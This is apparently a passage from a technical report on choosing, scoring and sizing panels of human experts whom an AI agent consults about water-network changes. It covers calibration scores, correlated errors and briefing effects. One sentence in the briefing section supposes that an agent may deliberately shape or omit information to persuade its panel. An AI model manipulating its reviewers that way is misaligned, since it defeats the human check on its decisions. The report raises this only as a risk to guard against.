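If an expert's percentiles are right and there are enough questions, 2*N* · *I* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the four shares, because they must add up to 1). The statistical-accuracy score is the chance that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the observed one. It is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right, so a high score is good.

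Suppose that a chemist and an engineer on the company's roster each answer ten questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2*N* · *I* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average if the percentiles are right | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Best possible result on ten questions | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Chemist | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| Engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

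For the chemist, each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 and each inner one 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The four add up to 0.311, and multiplying by 20 gives 6.22. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about one time in ten, so the chemist may have been unlucky. The engineer is almost certainly overconfident, because the engineer's 90% intervals contained the true value only four times out of ten, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 500 tests.

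Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. By convention, a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so too many true values fell in the interval just below this expert's medians, and the expert scored 0.39. The other expert scored 0.83. The chi-squared distribution is also only a rough approximation with ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not ranking experts by finer differences.

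### Informativeness

An expert who is asked what percentage of households in a district will notice brown water could answer 5, 50 and 95 every time. If the true percentages are spread evenly between 0 and 100, these answers are well calibrated but of little help, like those of the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day.

The Classical Model therefore also scores informativeness, which measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a neutral background. The background usually spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range. If *rᵢ* is the fraction of the range that an interval covers, informativeness is

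Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*).

The vague expert's intervals cover 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range, the same as *p*, so the score is 0. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has intervals that cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the range, and scores 1.15. Where a quantity has no natural limits, the range runs from the lowest 5th percentile any expert gave to the highest 95th, stretched if necessary to include the true value, with another 10% added at each end.

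An expert's combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Accuracy usually dominates because it varies much more. The chemist's accuracy score is about 56 times the engineer's, so the engineer would have to be about 56 times as informative to match the chemist's combined score. Narrow intervals therefore can't make up for being wrong most of the time. Cooke designed these scores to weight experts' answers when pooling them, but a company can also use them to decide whom to ask.

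### How much experts differ

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. If all had been well calibrated, only about one in twenty should have scored that low.

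The differences between experts might still be luck. Some people may have been tired or drawn questions that didn't suit them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that every "scrambled expert" had one real answer to each question, but from a mixture of people. They did this 1,000 times for each study and scored the scrambled panels in the same way as the real ones. If the differences between experts were only noise, a real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

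Shuffling lowers a panel's average score when some members are good and others bad. For example, if one member of a panel of two has the best possible counts (1, 4, 4, 1) and the other has the engineer's (3, 2, 2, 3), their average accuracy score is 0.42. Shuffling divides the misses between them, so both will typically have counts near the chemist's (2, 3, 3, 2), and the average falls to about 0.10.

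If the differences between experts were noise, the real panel's average should have beaten 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences may still have been noise in about a fifth of the studies, so some panels may have no better or worse members.

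This is very strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across the questions in one test, but weaker evidence that the same people will be better next year. An expert who was ill on the day would do badly on every question, and that would appear as a real difference in the shuffling test. The company can check whether the differences last by comparing each expert's scores from one quarter to the next.

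If the company's roster resembled these panels, only about 10 of its 40 experts would score above 0.05. With three experts on each of 200 monthly consultations, each of those ten would have to give 60 answers a month, compared with 15 if all 40 shared the work equally. The company may do better to train the overconfident experts, or to correct their numbers once it has a long enough record to show, for example, that events they rate 20% likely happen 50% of the time.

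### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Many consultations involve a yes-or-no question, such as whether a flow reversal will make the water cloudier than the law allows. The Classical Model has a version for such questions, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more calibration questions. A company can instead score each probability separately.

The Brier score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an expert gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

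The logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score for rare harms. Suppose that 2% of changes are harmful, and compare an expert who always answers 2% with one who always answers 0.2%. Their average Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.0196 and 0.0199. Their logarithmic scores are 0.098 and 0.126, so the expert who understates the risk tenfold does 29% worse. The logarithmic score becomes infinite if an expert answers 0% and the event happens, so the company should not accept 0% or 100% as answers.

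Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, objects to averaging scores of this kind. In his example, two forecasters give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. When the calibrated forecaster gives a probability, it rains on exactly that share of days. For the sharp forecaster, it always rains after a forecast above 50% and never after one below. The sharp forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but that forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.17.

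This preference is reasonable if somebody knows the sharp forecaster's record and can use it to correct the forecasts. An agent that took each 45% at face value would make poor decisions. The company should therefore also keep a table for each expert showing how often events happened at each probability the expert stated.

Every consultation with a known outcome is also a calibration question, so an operating agent produces new ones with little extra work. Each expert gives 15 answers a month, which is as many as Hanea and Nane want for a whole test. But if 2% of the changes are harmful, an expert will judge only three or four harmful ones a year, so it may take years to tell a good expert from a poor one by yes-or-no answers.

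Estimates of quantities are more informative, since the peak cloudiness after a change can be compared with the expert's estimate even if the water stays clear. However, three percentiles give little information about small risks. At the company's prices, a change is worth making only if the chance of harm is below about 2.4%, and the Classical Model spreads the last 5% of probability evenly between the expert's 95th percentile and the end of the range. The company should therefore ask for both the percentiles and the probability of a breach, and score them separately.

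### Refused actions hide their outcomes

The company never learns whether a refused change would have done harm, so it can score experts only on the changes that went ahead, which are not a fair sample.

Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance of harm to each of 100 proposed changes, and 10 of them would in fact be harmful, so the engineer is perfectly calibrated. The panel refuses 40 of the changes, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Of the 60 that go ahead, one does harm, or 1.7%. The engineer appears to exaggerate risks sixfold, while a colleague who answered 2% every time appears almost perfect. If the company chooses experts by scores based on these outcomes, it will gradually fill its panels with people who understate risk. The bias grows as the panel gets better at refusing harmful changes, because fewer of them remain in the record.

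If one expert's veto is enough to stop a change, experts who refuse too often are never proved wrong, because the changes they block have no outcome to check.

The company can reduce the bias in several ways:

- It can take calibration questions from logs that predate the panel, when nobody was removing the risky changes.
- It can ask about facts that it can check without making the change, such as how much sediment a hydrant sample will contain.
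- It can ask what will happen if the change does not go ahead, for example whether the district will lose pressure within 48 hours. A refusal reveals that answer.
- It can let a random share of refused changes through and give them more weight. If one in ten goes ahead, four of the 40 refused changes do, and on average 0.9 of them does harm. Counting each of these ten times gives 9 harmful changes, which with the one already observed restores the true 10%.

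The random share gives an unbiased estimate but would cause about $360,000 of harm per 100 proposals at the company's prices. It makes sense only for changes whose worst result is cheap and reversible. Even then, an estimate based on so few cases will vary widely from month to month.

### Learning which expert to ask

A single score for each expert does not show who is best for a particular case, because the chemist may be better than the engineer on chlorine but worse on pressure. Learning-to-defer methods match cases to experts, and an agent can use them to choose its panel while still making the decision itself.

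In the version with several experts, each expert *j* has an expected cost for each case:

expected cost = *αⱼ* × (chance that expert *j* is wrong on this case) + *βⱼ*,

where *αⱼ* is the cost of an error and *βⱼ* is the fee. The best single choice is the expert with the lowest expected cost. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, extended this to several experts at once. They proved that, if the costs simply add up, the best set of *k* is the *k* experts with the lowest expected costs.

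Suppose that an error costs $20,000 and that every expert charges $200. For one flow reversal, the system estimates that the engineer has an 8% chance of being wrong, a technician who knows the district 9% and the chemist 12%. Their expected costs are $1,800, $2,000 and $2,600, so the system would choose the engineer and the technician for a panel of two.

The method of Montreuil and colleagues can also vary *k* from case to case. On a standard set of small photographs, majority votes were right 95.5% of the time when *k* varied and 94.7% of the time with the best fixed *k*, which used slightly more resources on average.

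Adding up each expert's costs separately ignores errors that experts share. If the engineer and the technician rely on the same outdated map of the pipes, they will tend to be wrong in the same cases, and the chemist would be a better second expert to consult.

Training such a system usually requires every expert to answer every training case. With 40 experts, 1,000 cases and $200 an answer, that would cost the water company $8 million. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduced this to at most one answer per case, or $200,000 at most. Their algorithm works as follows:

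1. It starts with a large set of candidate rules for matching cases to experts.
2. For each training case, it picks one expert at random. The more the remaining rules disagree about that expert on that case, the more likely it is to ask.
3. It gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by the chance that it would have asked for it, so that rarely requested answers are not underrepresented.
4. It discards the rules that are doing clearly worse than the best one.

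On ten public datasets, the method was about as accurate as asking every expert and used less than 40% of the usual number of answers. The reduction was larger with more experts. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one category and guessed on the others. Real engineers' strengths are less clear-cut, so the system would probably need more answers to tell them apart.

Picking experts at random also lets the company find out whether those it doesn't currently favour have improved. It could reserve one place on some panels for a randomly chosen member of the roster.

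DeSalvo and colleagues assume that the right answer to every training case is known, but it isn't known for refused actions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on missing expert answers, limits on experts' workload and experts who were absent from the training data. The work on missing answers doesn't solve the company's problem, because the company has the experts' answers to a refused change but not the outcome.

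### Cost, small samples and rare cases

One objection to testing experts is that good calibration questions take a lot of work to write. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the effort goes into wording the real questions precisely, which analysts should do anyway, and that this work often suggests calibration questions. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it.

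For the water company, asking 40 experts 15 questions each would cost $120,000 if every answer cost as much as one in a real consultation. If 2% of the 200 changes that go to the panel each month are harmful, and better selection raised the share of harmful changes that the panel stops from 80% to 85%, the company would save $80,000 a month and recover the cost in six weeks. The company would have to measure whether selection helps that much. Experts may be more willing to take a test than managers fear, since only one of the 124 people at Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused to have their estimates used.

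Another objection is that a few questions can't separate good experts from bad ones. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five questions and a 14% chance on ten. Even on ten questions, the overconfident expert scores below 0.05 only 54% of the time. A single test of ten questions is therefore too little evidence to drop an expert from the roster. A company that consults every day can keep adding to each expert's record, although twenty answers about the same burst pipe should count for little more than one answer.

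The objection about rare cases is harder to answer because the Classical Model assumes that experts who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) found that experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and recommended treating experts equally if no relevant calibration questions exist.

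A water company can test experts on many questions about routine flushing but very few about poisoning or the collapse of a trunk main, where expert judgment matters most. It could write more questions from near misses and incidents at other utilities, and score experts separately for each type of decision. For an emergency unlike any in those records, it would have to choose experts by their knowledge of the subject.

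## How many experts to ask when their errors overlap

The water company sends each consultation to three experts. If they miss too many harmful changes, the company could ask more people, since each extra answer costs only $200. This helps more if the experts make different mistakes. For example, a sixth engineer adds little if all six rely on the same outdated pipe map.

Error correlation measures how much experts' errors tend to go in the same direction on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. From here on, *r* stands for this correlation, not for the share of good changes that a panel refuses.

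### Averaging estimates

Suppose the company asks *k* experts to estimate the peak cloudiness after a change, and averages their answers. Each expert's error averages zero over many cases and has the same variance σ², which is the average of the squared error. The errors of any two experts have correlation *r*, so the product of those errors averages *r*σ².

The panel's error is the sum of the *k* errors divided by *k*. Squaring the sum gives *k* squares, which average σ² each, and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different experts' errors, which average *r*σ² each. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the panel's error:

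[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ²] / *k*² = σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

Adding experts shrinks only the second term, (1 − *r*)/*k*. The first term comes from the error they share, which averaging can't remove. At a correlation of 0.3, the average of even an unlimited panel still has 30% of a single expert's variance.

If the errors were independent, *n* experts would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the panel's variance and solving for *n* gives the effective number of experts:

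*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this smaller number tend to be "remarkably low".

| Error correlation | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | Any number |
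|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Three experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide more information than any number of experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the company asked all 40 experts on its roster and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would pay $8,000 for as much information as 3.1 independent experts could give.

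Overlap also makes it riskier to add a weaker expert. If two experts' errors are independent, their average is more accurate than the better expert alone if the weaker one's typical error is less than 73% larger. That limit falls to 46% at an error correlation of 0.3 and to 23% at 0.6.

A less accurate expert can be the better second one to consult if their errors overlap less with the first expert's. If an engineer and a technician are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their estimates leaves 80% of the engineer's error variance. Replacing the technician with a chemist whose error variance is 30% higher, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the engineer's, reduces that to 63%.

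### Majority votes

Overlapping errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose each expert judges 80% of changes correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But suppose every expert misjudges the same one change in ten, perhaps because the pipe map is wrong, and they err independently on the rest. To be right 80% of the time overall, each expert must be right 89% of the time on the rest. A majority of three is then right 87% of the time overall and a majority of five 89%. No panel can exceed 90%, whatever its size. *Odds Law* (2026) makes the same point about committees in general: adding voters doesn't help in a situation that makes the whole committee wrong.

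Overlap also makes a unanimous answer less reliable. If errors were independent, five experts who all agreed would be wrong about one time in a thousand. In the example with the bad map, they are wrong one time in six. A divided panel is right more often (97%) than a unanimous one (83%), because disagreement shows that the change is not one that every expert gets wrong.

Real panels are less extreme, but a unanimous one can still mislead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of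 the predicted 0.02%. These answers were still more reliable than the majority answers on items that divided the panel, which were wrong 37% of the time.

### Where the overlap comes from

Experts can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. Cooke notes in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) that scientists on a panel have similar training and follow the same literature. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), people who decide separately also tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. At the water company, every engineer may read the same sensor log and run the same hydraulic model. An error in the agent's briefing can also spread to every answer. Experts who secretly coordinate will make the same mistakes too.

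Errors in forecasts also overlap because nobody can foresee some events. If a digger hits the main on the day of the flow reversal, every forecast of clear water will be wrong. Adding experts can't remove this error, and the error doesn't mean the panel was badly chosen. A panel's errors will therefore probably correlate more on forecasts than on present facts, such as how much sediment is in the main today.

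Experts who consult the same AI assistant may inherit its mistakes, and using different assistants may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Spiro also calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the stated probability, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. A good deal of the 0.77 therefore reflects the unpredictability of the outcomes.

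Whether people absorb the models' errors is less clear. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus forecasts had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a shared assistant can even reduce overlap in errors. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees to judge whether lung nodules on scans were cancerous, then compared the accuracy of every possible three-person majority vote with the accuracy expected if the trainees had erred independently.

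| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Only during training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Only during diagnosis | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Help from the AI during diagnosis cut the loss from overlap by more than half, while help during training alone slightly increased it. The trainees without help already shared many mistakes, and the AI, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans, probably corrected some of them. Experienced engineers may share fewer mistakes, so the company shouldn't assume that an assistant would help its panel in the same way.

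The company also cannot count on experts to allow for the overlap themselves. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when they were not.

### Estimating overlap from past answers

The company can estimate *r* from any set of questions with known answers that several experts have answered. For estimates of quantities, it can use a simple method from *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025). It averages the product of two experts' errors on the same question over all pairs, then divides the result by the average squared error. If the average product is 0.12 and the average squared error is 0.40, *r* is 0.3.

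The analyst should use the raw errors. The usual correlation formula first subtracts each expert's average error, so if a faulty sensor made every expert's estimate 2 units too low, it would hide the largest error they share. When estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the company should also compare logarithms, because otherwise a single extreme error may determine the whole result. Cooke found that the average percentage error in 10,189 expert forecasts never stabilized, because ever larger errors kept appearing.

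For yes-or-no answers, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the shares of cases on which two experts are wrong, and *b* the share on which both are. The correlation is

*r* = (*b* − *w*₁*w*₂) / √(*w*₁(1 − *w*₁)*w*₂(1 − *w*₂)).

Suppose an engineer and a technician judged the same 200 changes and each was wrong on 40. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8. If both were wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors, *r*, is (0.09 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.31.

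Kohli averaged this figure over all 36 pairs of models and put the result into the formula for the effective number. To estimate the uncertainty, Kohli 10,000 times drew 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculated the effective number. It was between 2.07 and 2.31 in 95% of the draws. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. To check this, Kohli used a calculation that doesn't need the assumption, dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and got 2.16. The estimates became stable at about 200 items.

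The roster as a whole can easily reach 200 shared cases, but this is almost impossible for each pair of experts. A roster of 40 contains 780 pairs, and a panel of three includes only three of them. With 200 consultations a month, an average pair shares less than one case a month and would need about 22 years to reach 200. The company can instead have the whole roster answer the same calibration questions, then compare the average correlation within groups, such as experts who use the same software, with the average between groups.

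Labels such as model family or developer are not, on their own, a reliable guide to which experts make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that checked product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. In Kohli's test the difference was much smaller (0.44 within families and 0.39 between them), and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers.

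The company should also estimate *r* separately for harmful and harmless changes, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does for AI models. If only 2% of changes are harmful, an overall estimate mostly reflects the harmless ones. It would be misleadingly low if experts raised different false alarms but all missed the same harmful changes. Four harmful changes a month are too few for an estimate, so the company would have to take most of its harmful cases from older logs and other utilities' incidents.

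### What studies of panel size have found

Diebold and colleagues used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists predict American growth and inflation every quarter. They drew random groups of different sizes from the forecasts made between 1968 and 2023, and measured the error of each group's average. The estimated correlation between the economists' errors was 0.80–0.84 for growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation. For forecasts of the next quarter, averaging five economists cut the squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, and averaging fifteen cut it by 19% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues conclude that going beyond five brings little benefit.

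This is strong evidence about how much economists' errors overlap, but weaker evidence that five is a special number. In the variance formula, a panel of *k* experts achieves 1 − 1/*k* of the largest possible reduction whatever the correlation, so five experts always achieve 80% of it. The correlation determines the size of the largest possible reduction, and the stakes determine whether the last 20% justifies consulting more experts. Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula describes the average over all possible groups even when some pairs' errors overlap more than others, so its close fit to their data doesn't show that all economists' errors overlap equally.

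Larger groups of doctors seem to diagnose more accurately. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled lists of possible diagnoses that physicians wrote separately for the same online cases. Groups of two did better than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to nine, the largest group mentioned. One likely reason is that a pooled list can improve whenever one member thinks of a disease the others missed, whereas an average of economic forecasts doesn't improve in this way. A water company that asks "What could go wrong with this change?" may therefore want more experts than one that asks for a probability.

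The economists in Diebold and colleagues' groups were chosen at random. If the company knows who has done well before, it can do better with fewer people. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked people by their record so far, averaged the estimates of the top few, and compared the error with that of the average individual. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates and about 28,000 economic forecasts.

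| Whose answer | Error reduction, laboratory | Error reduction, economists |
|---|---|---|
| The one person with the best record | 25% | 10% |
| The top two to ten, averaged | 42% | 24% |
| Everyone, averaged | 37% | 21% |

The small groups clearly beat the single best performer. Their lead over the whole crowd in this table could be chance, but even matching a crowd of 40 with a handful of people would save a lot of money. Mannes and colleagues recommend three to six people, so five is a reasonable default. When they let students choose whose forecasts to use, the students most often chose just two economists, which was too few.

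Cooke is more sceptical of large panels. He analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 questions with known answers. The average correlation between experts was 0.39, measured by where the true value fell within each expert's stated probability distribution. Members of larger panels had somewhat better statistical accuracy, but the averages of their best estimates had larger percentage errors. Both relationships were weak and came from panels on different subjects, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if one company enlarged its own panel.

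Cooke recommends that we "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Averaging everyone's best estimates gave a mean percentage error thousands of times larger than using the estimate of each panel's most statistically accurate member. A few enormous errors dominate that comparison, and Cooke apparently picked the best member using the same questions on which he then measured the errors, which favours selection. Still, Mannes and colleagues also found that choosing people by their record helps, though several good experts did better than the best one alone, so the company should select a few.

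Agreement among the experts did not predict how well Cooke's panels performed. Experts who agreed with the others tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate in inaccurate panels. Managers may find this hard to accept. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes ongoing research in which people who saw only consultants' specialities preferred a varied group, but people who saw only the consultants' predictions preferred those who gave similar answers.

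Adding experts can make a majority vote less accurate. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, studied groups that face mostly easy questions and a few on which most members are wrong. Suppose that each expert is right 90% of the time on eight changes in ten and 40% of the time on the other two, which again makes 80% overall. A majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, five 85.7%, seven 85.6% and 101 only about 80%. Five experts are already nearly always right on the easy changes, so adding more helps little there. On the hard ones, a larger panel is more likely to reflect the mistaken majority of the profession, while a small panel sometimes happens to consist mostly of people who are right.

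According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, groups of about five to seven did best in such conditions. This result comes from mathematical models of majority votes among randomly chosen members. It doesn't apply to averaged estimates, whose expected squared error never rises when the company adds an equally good expert. The best size also depends on the voting rule, because a company that stops a change whenever two experts object would catch more of the hard cases with a larger panel, but would also refuse more good changes.

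### When to stop adding experts

The company should ask another expert as long as the expected gain is worth more than $200. For averaged estimates, the variance formula shows that going from *k* to *k* + 1 experts reduces the variance by σ²(1 − *r*)/(*k*(*k* + 1)). If losses grow with the square of the error, and *L* is the average loss when the company relies on one expert, another expert is worth asking when

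*L*(1 − *r*) / (*k*(*k* + 1)) > $200.

Suppose the company uses the estimate to decide how long to flush a main, and loses $5,000 on average when it relies on one expert. It should ask five experts if their errors are independent, four if the correlation is 0.3 and three if it is 0.6. The panel size changes slowly with the correlation, but the remaining average loss rises from $1,000 with independent errors to $2,375 at a correlation of 0.3 and $3,667 at 0.6.

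When experts vote, the company needs to know how many more harmful changes a larger panel would stop. Suppose that 15% of harmful changes look safe to every expert, and that each expert independently recognises 85% of the others. A majority of three then stops about 80% of harmful changes, as the company's panel does. Suppose also that a panel of any size would refuse the same 5% of good changes that the current panel refuses. The value of extra experts is then the chance that a change is harmful, times the $400,000 that a harmful change costs, times the increase in the share of harmful changes stopped. The panel needs an odd number of experts to guarantee a majority, so the company would add them in pairs, at $400 a pair.

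| Panel size | Harmful changes stopped | Value of the extra pair at 2% risk | Value of the extra pair at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 72.3% to 79.8% | $610 | $1,520 |
| From 3 to 5 | 79.8% to 82.7% | $230 | $580 |
| From 5 to 7 | 82.7% to 84.0% | $100 | $250 |

The company should therefore ask three experts about a change with a 2% risk of harm and five about one with a 5% risk. Larger panels would be worth more if they also reduced the share of good changes refused. At 2% risk, each percentage point of reduction would be worth about $98 per consultation.

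The company could ask two experts first and a third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. In the earlier example where one change in ten fools everyone, the first two agree 82% of the time, so this would save about $164 per consultation. But if a second round of questions adds $1,000 of delay, the delay would cost about $178 per consultation on average, so asking all three at once is slightly cheaper.

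If a harmful change cost $4 million, the same calculation would justify asking nine experts at 2% risk, but they would still miss more than 15% of harmful changes. Looking for experts with different information would then be better. If that reduced the share of harmful changes that fool everyone from 15% to 10%, three experts would stop 84.5% of harmful changes, more than seven do now. But under a majority rule, replacing only one of the three experts would not be enough, because two engineers with the same wrong map would still outvote a chemist who had tested the water.

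## What the experts see before they answer

Three experts with different knowledge can still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading briefing first. The water company therefore has to decide whether its experts see the agent's recommendation and one another's answers before they answer. Seeing either may correct a mistake, but it also makes the answers less independent.

### How one briefing can move a whole panel

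Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen or given. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright) cites work by Tversky and Kahneman on people who state a middle value before estimating the extremes. They usually move too little from the middle, so their range is too narrow. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The risk is greatest when people have little time and know that the machine is usually better than they are.

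Suppose three experts would put the chance of harm from a change at 1%, 3% and 5%. The average is 3%, above the 2.4% at which a change stops being worth making, so the company would refuse it. But suppose each expert first reads the agent's estimate of 0.2% and moves halfway towards it. They answer 0.6%, 1.6% and 2.6%, which average 1.6%, so the company would approve the change. Asking more experts would not correct this, because reading the estimate moves them all in the same direction.

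A briefing can mislead experts even if it contains no numbers. If the agent leaves out that a contractor replaced a valve last week, experts who rely on the briefing can't take that into account. Such an omission may be accidental, but an agent may also deliberately try to persuade its panel.

### Human and AI judging separately

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In the usual one, the AI gives advice and a person decides. In the other, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

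Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were doctors assessing skin lesions or growths in the bowel. Others, mostly lay people, judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews or whether an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI help, and worked out the decision the tree would have produced.

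The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. In four datasets, the range of plausible gains included zero. The tree was also clearly better in 11 of 16 further comparisons where people saw an explanation along with the AI's advice. It was worse in three, all in a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

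The gain came from the third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Share of all cases | Right after seeing the AI's advice | Right when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In 100 cases, the second person would settle about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, while a person given the AI's advice would settle about 17 or 18 correctly. People given the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right.

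This is good evidence that people use AI advice badly, but not much evidence about automation bias. In six of the ten datasets, people had already judged the case without the AI, so they had their own answer. An expert who reads the agent's recommendation first has no such answer and may be easier to sway. The tree also brings in a second person in 20–49% of cases, so some of the gain probably comes from that person rather than from independence. Berger and colleagues only combined existing answers, so it's unknown whether people would judge as carefully if they knew that someone else might settle the case.

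### The signal-detection model

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal-detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here a person who disagrees with the AI has to tell right advice from wrong advice. The hit rate *HR* is the share of right advice that the person takes, and the false-alarm rate *FAR* is the share of wrong advice that the person takes. If *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

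discrimination *d′* = *z*(*HR*) − *z*(*FAR*)

response bias *c* = −½[*z*(*HR*) + *z*(*FAR*)].

A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive *c* means the person tends to reject advice, right or wrong. The pooled rates in the table (34% and 20%) give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and took too little of it overall.

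Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. The two arrangements are then right this often:

with advice: *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *FAR*) + (1 − *h*)*a* · *HR*

judging separately: *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*a* · *h*.

In both lines, the first term covers the cases where the person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover their disagreements. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, accuracy is 82% with advice at the pooled rates and 90% with separate judging. For advice to match separate judging, the person would have to accept, for example, 80% of right advice and only 20% of wrong advice, a *d′* of about 1.7.

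The model picked the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. It also shows when advice should work better than the tree. In the hotel-review task the AI was right 87% of the time, so people could have matched or beaten the tree by following the AI more often. However, the assumption of independent errors overstates the tree's accuracy. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, so some cases were hard for both people and the AI.

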